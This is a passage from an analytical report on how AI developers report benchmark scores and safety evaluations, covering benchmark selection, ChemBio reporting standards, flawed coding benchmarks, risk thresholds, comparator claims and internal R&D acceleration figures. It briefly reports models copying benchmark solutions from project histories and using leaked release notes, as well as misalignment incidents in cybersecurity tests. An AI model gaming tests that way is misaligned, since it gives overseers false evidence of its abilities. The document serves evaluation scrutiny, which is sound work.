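None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. But Epoch could only have detected fairly large exaggerations with this method, because with standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, a gap had to reach about 4 to 6 points to be significant.

Developers' scores may tend to be slightly higher than Epoch's. Mistral did not publish a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Among the other seven models, six of the developers' figures are higher than Epoch's, and the average difference is 1.1 points. If higher and lower figures were equally likely, six or more of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time, so this could easily be chance. A developer could also gain a point honestly by using the prompt and settings that suit its model.

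A one-point lean is small compared with the effect of selecting which benchmarks to report. In the earlier example, choosing five of 20 benchmarks turned a tie into an apparent 3.6-point lead, although every reported score was accurate. On this evidence, readers can mostly trust a reported GPQA Diamond score, and missing scores are a greater concern.

That reassurance may not apply to other kinds of test. GPQA Diamond is a question-and-answer test, so a better harness can do little to raise the score. The harness matters far more on tests such as SWE-bench Verified. One sound score is also weak evidence that a developer's other scores are sound. Epoch found nothing significantly wrong with Meta's GPQA figure for Llama 4 Maverick, yet Meta promoted the same release with a Chatbot Arena score that belonged to a different version.

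### What system cards disclose about safety tests

Readers of a safety claim need to know how the developer ran the test, because careless testing can make a model look safer than it is. In 2025, researchers published STREAM, a reporting standard for benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups.

| Part of the report | What STREAM asks the developer to state |
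|---|---|
| Relevance | The threat the test relates to, the results that would confirm or rule out a dangerous ability, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how well the grading worked |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on during the test, and the methods used to get the best performance from the model |
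| Performance | The average or maximum score, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Human scores and who the people were, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, the evidence that would have overturned it, forecasts, the time allowed for studying the results before release, and any disagreements |

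In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria in the comparison because some, such as those for human and automatic grading, are alternatives. For eight of these, at least one card fully met the criterion on at least one test. For another eight, at least one card partly met it. No card met the remaining seven.

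Reporting on individual tests was less complete than these totals suggest, because the companies disclosed different details. OpenAI's card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best-reported test met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19. Google gave margins of error for a virology test but omitted the human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

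OpenAI reported results on a virology test without warning that the test's format might hide an improvement. In the test, a model must find out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, the organisation that built the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of the system card would have seen no progress in a dangerous skill, but the easier version may have been saturated. OpenAI did state which format it used, and it could not have followed advice that SecureBio had not yet published.

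Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of the human scores comes from a harder version of the virology test, which makes the model look better in that comparison. Even so, an official told that the model performs about as well as experts would have a very different impression of the danger than one told only that it outperforms earlier Gemini models.

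None of the three cards included a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic, for example, used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without a sample question, a reader cannot tell whether a high score requires recalling facts or planning the steps of an attack.

Companies have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy. A sample question might help an attacker, and elicitation methods can be commercially valuable. STREAM therefore lets a developer withhold sensitive details if an independent party has checked them and says so publicly. Companies have less reason to omit the number of questions or the margin of error, which would help an attacker very little.

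The comparison is more than a year old and covers only one kind of danger and three cards. Those cards were among the most detailed of their time, so the average card was probably worse. The companies wrote them before STREAM existed, and the three people who made the comparison had all helped to write the standard. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment, and their impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time.

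The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from training data to the effects of a model after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average of 41 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each.

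The 17-point drop comes from a loose comparison. According to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, and it set a stricter standard for several of them. The set of companies also changed. Part of the drop is real, because some companies stopped disclosing information, but the size of that part can't be worked out from the averages.

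Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to report tests of capability and risk but say little about their methods, and outsiders usually could not repeat the tests. Only some developers let outside evaluators examine a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This omission affects capability claims most directly, because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the skill.

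### What a missing score can mean

Agarwal and Jain (2026) found scores missing when they compared Indian models with the world's strongest in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*. They list four possible reasons for a score being "not reported": the developer did not run the test, the developer ran it but did not disclose the result, the developer left it out for strategic reasons, or the test did not apply to the model. The public record rarely shows which reason applies.

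Developers often leave out a benchmark because it is saturated, meaning that leading models already score near the maximum. None of the four leading models in the survey has a published score on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, scores 90.6% and 98.6% on these. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, Sarvam-105B scores 11.2% with tools and Claude Opus 5 scores 64.7%, so the missing scores should not be taken as a sign that the leading developers are hiding worse results.

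Developers may also leave out a benchmark because it is expensive to run. A developer can run the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond quickly, but Anthropic's 25 runs of SWE-bench Verified for Opus 4.6 required 12,500 attempts at software problems. Cost is a less convincing excuse when the developer is a large company or reported the same benchmark for its previous model.

Innocent omissions make bad results easier to hide, because a reader can infer less from a missing score when there are many good reasons to leave one out. Suppose a model does badly on 20 of 100 benchmarks, and its developer omits all 20. If the developer also omits 40 of the other 80 because they are saturated, expensive or flawed, only a third of the missing scores are bad. If it omits only five of the other 80, four fifths of the missing scores are bad, and a reader would be right to assume that any given missing score is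 a bad one.

Flaws in benchmarks give developers many good reasons to leave out results. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI system to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for missing instructions, faulty software and wrong answers. It flagged major problems in 25.7% of all tasks and in 42.2% of those on safety and alignment. These rates are probably too high, because when the researchers checked the system against three sets of faults that people had already identified, only 41% to 58% of its findings exactly matched a known fault. Applying those match rates to the whole collection would leave 10% to 15% of tasks with a major problem. That estimate is also rough and could be too low, because some of the unmatched findings were real faults that nobody had listed.

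SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of a withdrawal. OpenAI created this version of SWE-bench in 2024, and many developers cited it in their announcements. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged others to do the same. It had audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each task. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. Most often, the automatic checks required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

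The 59.4% is the failure rate among tasks that were hard for a strong model, not across the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. A model that could not solve any of these would score at most 84%, about three points above the best published score of 80.9%, which leaves little room to distinguish stronger models. A model that has seen the answers could score above 84%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them used knowledge of the software's later release notes.

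OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, the test on which Rolfes had cited Anthropic's lead, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. Its AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by software engineers found 249 (34.1%).

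The best model's score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so at least 7.7 points of that score must come from broken tasks. By the engineers' count, the minimum is 14 points. Some of these points may come from faulty checks that accept incomplete work, and some may come from copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

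These look like honest withdrawals. OpenAI published its reasons, used its own model as an example of contamination, and retracted a recommendation it had made five months earlier. However, in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task in either audit. Outsiders therefore cannot recalculate old scores on the sound tasks alone to see whether the faults favoured one company's models over another's.

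Ganhotra also criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for continuing to publish their SWE-bench scores after adding footnotes about memorised answers. A score with a warning seems better than no score, provided that the warning indicates roughly how large the problem is. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page about the benchmark and Epoch's own runs of it, carries the label "Flawed". Ganhotra asks for a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, which would give readers the most information.

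Developers continue to cite some tests after faults in them become known. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in 2025 announcements came after that report. Known faults alone do not explain why a developer drops one flawed test and keeps another.

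Developers sometimes publish unfavorable results. OpenAI's results table for Astra includes Humanity's Last Exam, on which Astra scores below Anthropic's models, even though OpenAI could have cited the benchmark's disputed answers as a reason to leave it out. OpenAI also published the index on which Astra trails Claude Fable 5.1.

Publishing this defeat counts slightly in OpenAI's favour. Humanity's Last Exam was the sixth most popular benchmark among developers of closed models in 2025, so many readers would have noticed its absence and could have looked up Anthropic's scores elsewhere. Publishing a defeat on a benchmark that hardly anyone else uses would be stronger evidence of candour, because nobody would have noticed if the score were left out.

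## Comparators and thresholds in safety claims

A developer that publishes every safety result must still say how much danger is too much, which requires comparing the results with something. It can claim that a model falls below a threshold, is no more dangerous than an earlier model or rivals' models, or gives people little help beyond what existing tools provide. Readers need different information to check each claim.

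| Claim | What a reader needs in order to check it |
|---|---|
| Below a threshold | The exact wording of the threshold and any changes to it, the tests and judgements behind the verdict, and the results that would have reversed it |
| No worse than an earlier model | Both models' results under the same test conditions, who can use each model and with which safeguards, and when the earlier model last had a full assessment |
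| Little added risk over existing tools | What the control group could use, how skilled the participants were, which models they had, and how large an effect the study could have missed |
| No worse than rivals' models | Which rival, how the developer tested it, how well its safeguards work, and how large the risk is without any comparison |

### Below a threshold

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 when it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

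Anthropic wrote both definitions, runs most of the tests and decides on the verdict. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, shows how much judgement the verdict involves. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On SecureBio's virology test, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. But when it had to design DNA that would evade screening by DNA synthesis companies, it met all the criteria for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic says it is hard to tell with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, so it treats Mythos 5.1 as if it does. This is sensible, because a mistake would lead to unnecessary safeguards rather than missing ones.

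The CB-2 verdict depends more on expert opinion. Anthropic asked specialists to rate Mythos 5.1's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any model a 4.

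Another exercise was less reassuring. Five PhD biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. The graders could not reliably tell plant-disease specialists' plans from those of the other biologists, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic accepts that the model largely closed the gap in expertise here, though it thinks the plant-disease specialists kept a modest edge. Mythos 5.1 therefore seems to give experts substantial help while falling short of the CB-2 threshold as Anthropic now words it.

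Anthropic changed the wording of its threshold for novel weapons between February and August 2026. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated threshold among the changes since the previous report. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the threshold used to cover models that significantly help attackers and now covers only models that functionally replace scarce human expertise. iXBT describes this as a loosening. Under the old wording, a reader could have argued that a model met the threshold if it saved experts meaningful time.

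The change may be justified. If a shortage of specialists is what prevents new weapons, testing whether the model can replace them is more relevant than testing whether it helps. Anthropic also gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as its most capable public models, even though it judged the model to be below CB-2, so the new wording affected the verdict more than the protection. But Anthropic was testing strong models while it was changing the threshold, and outsiders cannot tell whether the results influenced the new wording. Anthropic could address this by publishing its verdict on current models under both versions.

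OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, Critical, also depends partly on judgement. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. The definition gives no number for "many" and no standard for how good the protection must be.

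On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical threshold. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first Critical model, and two days later it began the release. Because Astra had crossed the threshold, OpenAI limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. "Cannot rule out" requires much less evidence than "has reached", so a developer that adds safeguards at the first stage is more cautious than one that waits for the second, even if both use the same threshold.

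Once a model has crossed a threshold, the safety claim depends on the safeguards. Anthropic writes that its protections keep the catastrophic risk from CB-1 abilities low, though not negligible. But *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a large gap in those protections that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logs.

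Anthropic later had a model search all these conversations, which found no clear malicious use, according to iXBT. However, Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February report. A reader who knew the threshold, the test scores and the list of safeguards would still have thought the protection was more complete than it was. To check this kind of claim, a reader also needs to know which users and uses the safeguards cover.

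### No worse than an earlier model

Anthropic often compares a new model with one it has already assessed to decide whether the new model crosses a threshold. It judged Opus 5.5 to be below CB-2 partly because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses. In May, Anthropic (2026) had similarly concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance its capabilities beyond those of Claude Mythos Preview. These comparisons save work because, if a thorough assessment finds one model acceptable, repeating every expensive trial on a weaker model will rarely change the conclusion.

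The result of a safety comparison depends on which earlier model the developer chooses. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic writes that the model does not advance the company's capabilities beyond those of its larger models, and that it poses more alignment risk than previous Sonnet models, though still very little. The first comparison is relevant to somebody who wants to know whether the release creates a new kind of danger, while the second matters more to a business replacing an older Sonnet model.

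A relative claim also carries over any mistake in the assessment of the earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, bases its view of alignment risk on Claude Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had rated "very low". Three weeks later, in its August report, the company raised its overall estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models to "low", explaining that recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The rating for Opus 5 had therefore rested on an estimate that Anthropic soon abandoned, although nothing about Opus 5 had changed.

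Opus 5.5 also has a "low" rating. Anthropic had raised its estimate before it released the model, but someone who compares the two system cards might conclude that Opus 5.5 is more dangerous than Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model has the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, a set of thousands of simulated situations. A model can score better than its predecessor and still get a worse rating because the developer has become less sure of its methods. Readers would understand the change better if each label came with a range of probabilities.

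Despite its audit result, Opus 5.5 did worse than other models on some safety tests. When Anthropic tested it as a coding and computer-use agent without the commercial product's extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

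Small changes to a test can also reverse a comparison. Anthropic recently updated its software for the virology test to work with newer models' reasoning settings. With the old version, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. With the new version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and all four scores are far above the experts' average. But a claim that one of these models is "no more capable" than the other would depend on which version of the software was used.

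Two equally capable models can pose different risks if more people can use one of them. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it has vetted, but it sells Opus 5.5 to the public. It deals with this difference by giving Opus 5.5 the biological safeguards of Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Opus 5 should get the same verdict as the similarly capable Mythos, provided that Anthropic has checked that the verdict still holds given that Opus 5 is faster and half the price.

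Comparisons with the previous model can hide a gradual increase in danger. If each of ten successive models is 5% more dangerous than the one before, each claim that the new model is "only slightly" worse will be true, but the tenth will be 63% more dangerous than the starting point (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63). Anthropic reduces this problem by also testing its strongest models against a threshold. A developer without a fixed threshold needs to regularly compare its new models with an earlier one that has had a full assessment.

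The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code published in July 2025, lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The reference model must have passed the full assessment or been on the market before the code was published. The developer must know enough about how the reference model works and have no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and the developer must know of no new danger or design difference likely to raise the risk. If all these conditions are met, the developer can skip independent outside evaluation for that risk.

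Requiring a full assessment helps prevent gradual drift, but the exception for older models weakens this safeguard because a model can qualify by age instead. The benchmark condition also rewards careless testing of the new model, because a pass lets the developer skip the outside evaluation that might expose the carelessness.

The test requires a developer to know the reference model, which is usually possible only with its own models or with open models whose files it can inspect. Developers therefore mostly compare a new model with their own earlier ones, and have little scope to justify a release by pointing to a rival's closed model.

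### Little added risk over existing tools

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. If 6% of would-be attackers could make a weapon with the internet alone and 8% could do so with a model, the marginal risk is two percentage points. Test scores cannot measure this directly, because they reflect the model's knowledge rather than what people achieve with it. The best way to measure it is to give the model to some people, withhold it from others, and compare the results.

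*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to have access to either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

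The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models appeared to make people slightly less successful (the ratio of the two rates is 0.79), but two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8% and reversed the result.

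The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but far fewer people succeeded. They calculate that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

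Other measures from the same trial look less reassuring. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step in 21 of the 22 cases. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this model after seeing how few people had finished, so its estimate deserves less weight than the main result, but it uses much more of the data.

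A developer could accurately report from this trial that AI models made "no significant difference" or that they raised success on a typical task by an estimated 42%, but both statements leave out too much. The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, since about 95% of the AI group still failed, but it is poor evidence that the models added no risk.

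The control group could use search engines, Wikipedia and YouTube, but the researchers blocked every AI tool, including AI summaries in search results. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so a control group without videos would probably have done worse and made the models look more useful. That comparison would be a poor guide to the real world, where attackers can watch videos too. The trial also measured the combined effect of models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all without their safety filters, so it cannot show what any one company's model added.

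For a model released today, a realistic control group would have access to the internet and existing models. Against that baseline, each new model can add little risk even as the total risk grows. Suppose attackers succeed 6% of the time with the internet alone, 8% with existing models, and 10% with a new model. The new model adds four percentage points compared with the internet alone but only two compared with existing models. If its successor raises the rate to 12%, the successor's developer can also report an increase of only two points, although attackers now succeed twice as often as they did without AI.

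The participants' skill also limits the conclusion. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They are a reasonable match for the people Anthropic has in mind for CB-1, but the trial provides little evidence about CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, which beginners may have been unable to spot and experts would be more likely to catch. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network, an international network of government AI bodies, recommends that evaluators state whether a test represents typical users, experts or people with malicious intentions. A developer that cites Hong and colleagues to reassure readers about experts would be making the mistake this advice is meant to prevent.

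The participants were also new to using AI for this kind of work. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. People with more practice might have got more help from the same models.

The models tested are now more than a year old. The trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Newer models score higher on biology tests, but higher scores may not mean more success in the laboratory. On the harder version of the virology test that Reed and colleagues discuss, o3 scored about double the human experts' average, yet beginners with access to o3 and similar models rarely completed the laboratory work. The trial is therefore a reason to doubt that benchmark scores translate directly into danger, but it cannot show that the models of late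 2026 help beginners as little as those of mid-2025 did.

Hong and colleagues also show how researchers can change a threshold fairly. They originally required participants to produce 100 billion copies of the virus's genetic material per millilitre, but after the experiment they lowered the requirement to 20 billion because the materials they had supplied made the original target too hard. They made the change before they knew which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either group. AI developers cannot easily hide a model's identity from the people who assess it, but they can write down a threshold before testing begins and judge the model by the original wording.

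The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the study's advisory board but no authority over the design, according to the paper. The researchers registered their main measure in advance and analysed the data without knowing who had used AI, which makes it hard for a funder to influence the result.

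### No worse than rivals' models

OpenAI and Anthropic both have policies under which some of their duties depend on what competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own protection stronger than the other developer's.

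Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

The new policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that if safety requires the second set of measures across the industry, anything less from Anthropic must be insufficient. He calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because the company can change it at any time.

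Readers can check whether OpenAI has followed its clause only if the company names the rival and publishes evidence about both sets of safeguards. To check Anthropic's clause, they need to know how the company measures a "significant lead". Whether it has one could depend on the benchmark, just as Astra was far ahead on ARC-AGI-3 but behind on a broader index. A developer normally wants to appear ahead, but this clause gives it more freedom if it is not ahead. Anthropic's announcement called Opus 5.5 "the new leading model". The company should use the same evidence to decide whether its lead is large enough to pause, or explain why different evidence is appropriate.

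Critics worry that such clauses let standards fall over time. Suppose three developers block 99%, 98% and 80% of dangerous requests. With clauses like OpenAI's, the first two could each lower their protection to just above 80% if they judged the increase in overall risk to be small. The least careful developer would then set the standard for all three, and the other two would not have broken any rules. If an even less careful company entered the market, the standard could fall again.

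The argument for comparing a model with its rivals is that the comparison measures the risk a release adds. If attackers can already use a rival model that blocks only 80% of dangerous requests, they may switch to it when a stricter model refuses. The stricter model's filters would then prevent little harm but still block some legitimate scientists. Its developer might also lose customers to the less careful company, which would leave more people using the less safe model. This argument is strongest when the rival has released an open model, because nobody can withdraw downloaded copies. It is weaker when the rival runs the model on its own servers and can still improve the safeguards.

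A model can be no worse than its rivals and still add risk. Suppose that each model gives a determined attacker a 5% chance of success, and that the chances are independent. An attacker who tries ten such models has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of succeeding with at least one. The tenth model adds only about three percentage points, and its developer can truthfully say that the model is no more dangerous than the other nine. If all ten models gave the same information, the tenth would add nothing. The developer therefore needs to show that attackers could have got the same help elsewhere, and similar average scores don't show this.

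The risk a model adds helps a company decide whether to release it, while the total risk helps a government decide whether the whole industry needs stricter rules, so both figures are useful. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Risk Reports are supposed to disclose when a model poses substantial risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from rivals' models. This is better than publishing only the comparison, because a reader who sees only a small added risk might assume that the total is small too.

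## Internal goals and the measures shown to the public

A developer publishes only some of the figures it collects. Staff use some measures to guide training and others to decide whether a model is ready for release, and the measures the company announces may differ from both.

### What outsiders know

Announced results are the easiest to study because anyone can read them. Baack and colleagues think the benchmarks in announcements are a curated subset, unlikely to match a developer's full internal suite. They inferred this without access to internal suites, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports it. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its list of what the company provided. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better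 successors with little or no human help.) The list includes the efficiency of training methods, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's results. The forecasts don't necessarily show the company's targets, since a company can expect a score without trying to reach it.

Developers document part of how they decide whether to release a model. System cards report whether models reached set thresholds, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about the use of AI in the company's own research, describes the effect of one early finding. After preliminary evidence on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI let staff run the model only in its more secure research environments. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week, and other models made up about 85% of the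 drop. OpenAI writes that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, but does not state which scores would have changed their decisions. Outsiders can only infer how much commercial results count in these decisions.

Outsiders know least about what developers optimise for. In one documented case, Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 for Chatbot Arena. Baack and colleagues write that developers in general optimise for benchmarks, sometimes by learning how a test works or by training on its questions. For most models, outsiders can only guess from the scores whether this happened, because a high score can also come from real ability.

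### Anthropic's 26% and its twofold threshold

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence therefore has to come from inside the companies. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype measure of this kind, the R&D Automation Index. By this measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Five days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card that reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

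The index uses an Epoch AI scale described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

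Anthropic's own models rated the work using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The 26% figure depends most on the border between AL3 (collaborative) and AL4 ("leads"). If the rater wrongly promoted one in ten collaborative tasks to "leads", the true share would be about 19%. But this kind of error could not easily explain the rise from under 1% unless the rater or the records changed between February and August.

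Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, and the company asks whether its rate of progress has doubled. It measures this with the AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If a developer's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 15, progress has accelerated by a factor of 1.5. According to Mowshowitz, the Opus 5.5 system card reported an acceleration by a factor of 1.5 or more.

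Claude can lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace of research, because the rest still takes time. Suppose that 26% of research time used to go on tasks that Claude now leads, 64% on tasks where it now collaborates, and 10% on everything else. Even if Claude finished its 26% instantly, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, and research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). To double the pace, the collaborative work would also have to go 1.6 times as fast (0.10 + 0.64 / 1.6 = 0.50). This limit is called Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic says it has run into this limit because human code review now holds up the growing amount of code Claude writes.

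Some of the work Claude leads may also be new. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the commentator Brinsa (2026) cites one Anthropic researcher who said staff used to skip some experiments because each could take two days to set up. If Claude now runs those experiments, its share of the work rises, but the extra experiments may not produce a better model.

The two findings are therefore compatible, but they leave very different impressions. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The Romanian headline of Mediafax's *Claude, asistentul AI creat de Anthropic, își va dezvolta următorul model* makes a much stronger claim, that Claude will develop its next model, although according to the article Claude does not yet work fully autonomously. A reader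 who saw only that Anthropic had found no sustained doubling might think little had changed, but with a speed-up of 1.5, progress that would have taken 18 months at the earlier rate takes a year.

### How close Anthropic was to the threshold

METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report cited a survey of how staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR could see more than the public could; its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one.

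In the public version of its next risk report, in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which Brinsa reports gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR is right, because a gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate.

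In an assessment published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's benchmark figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

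| Measure | What it captures | Result |
|---|---|---|
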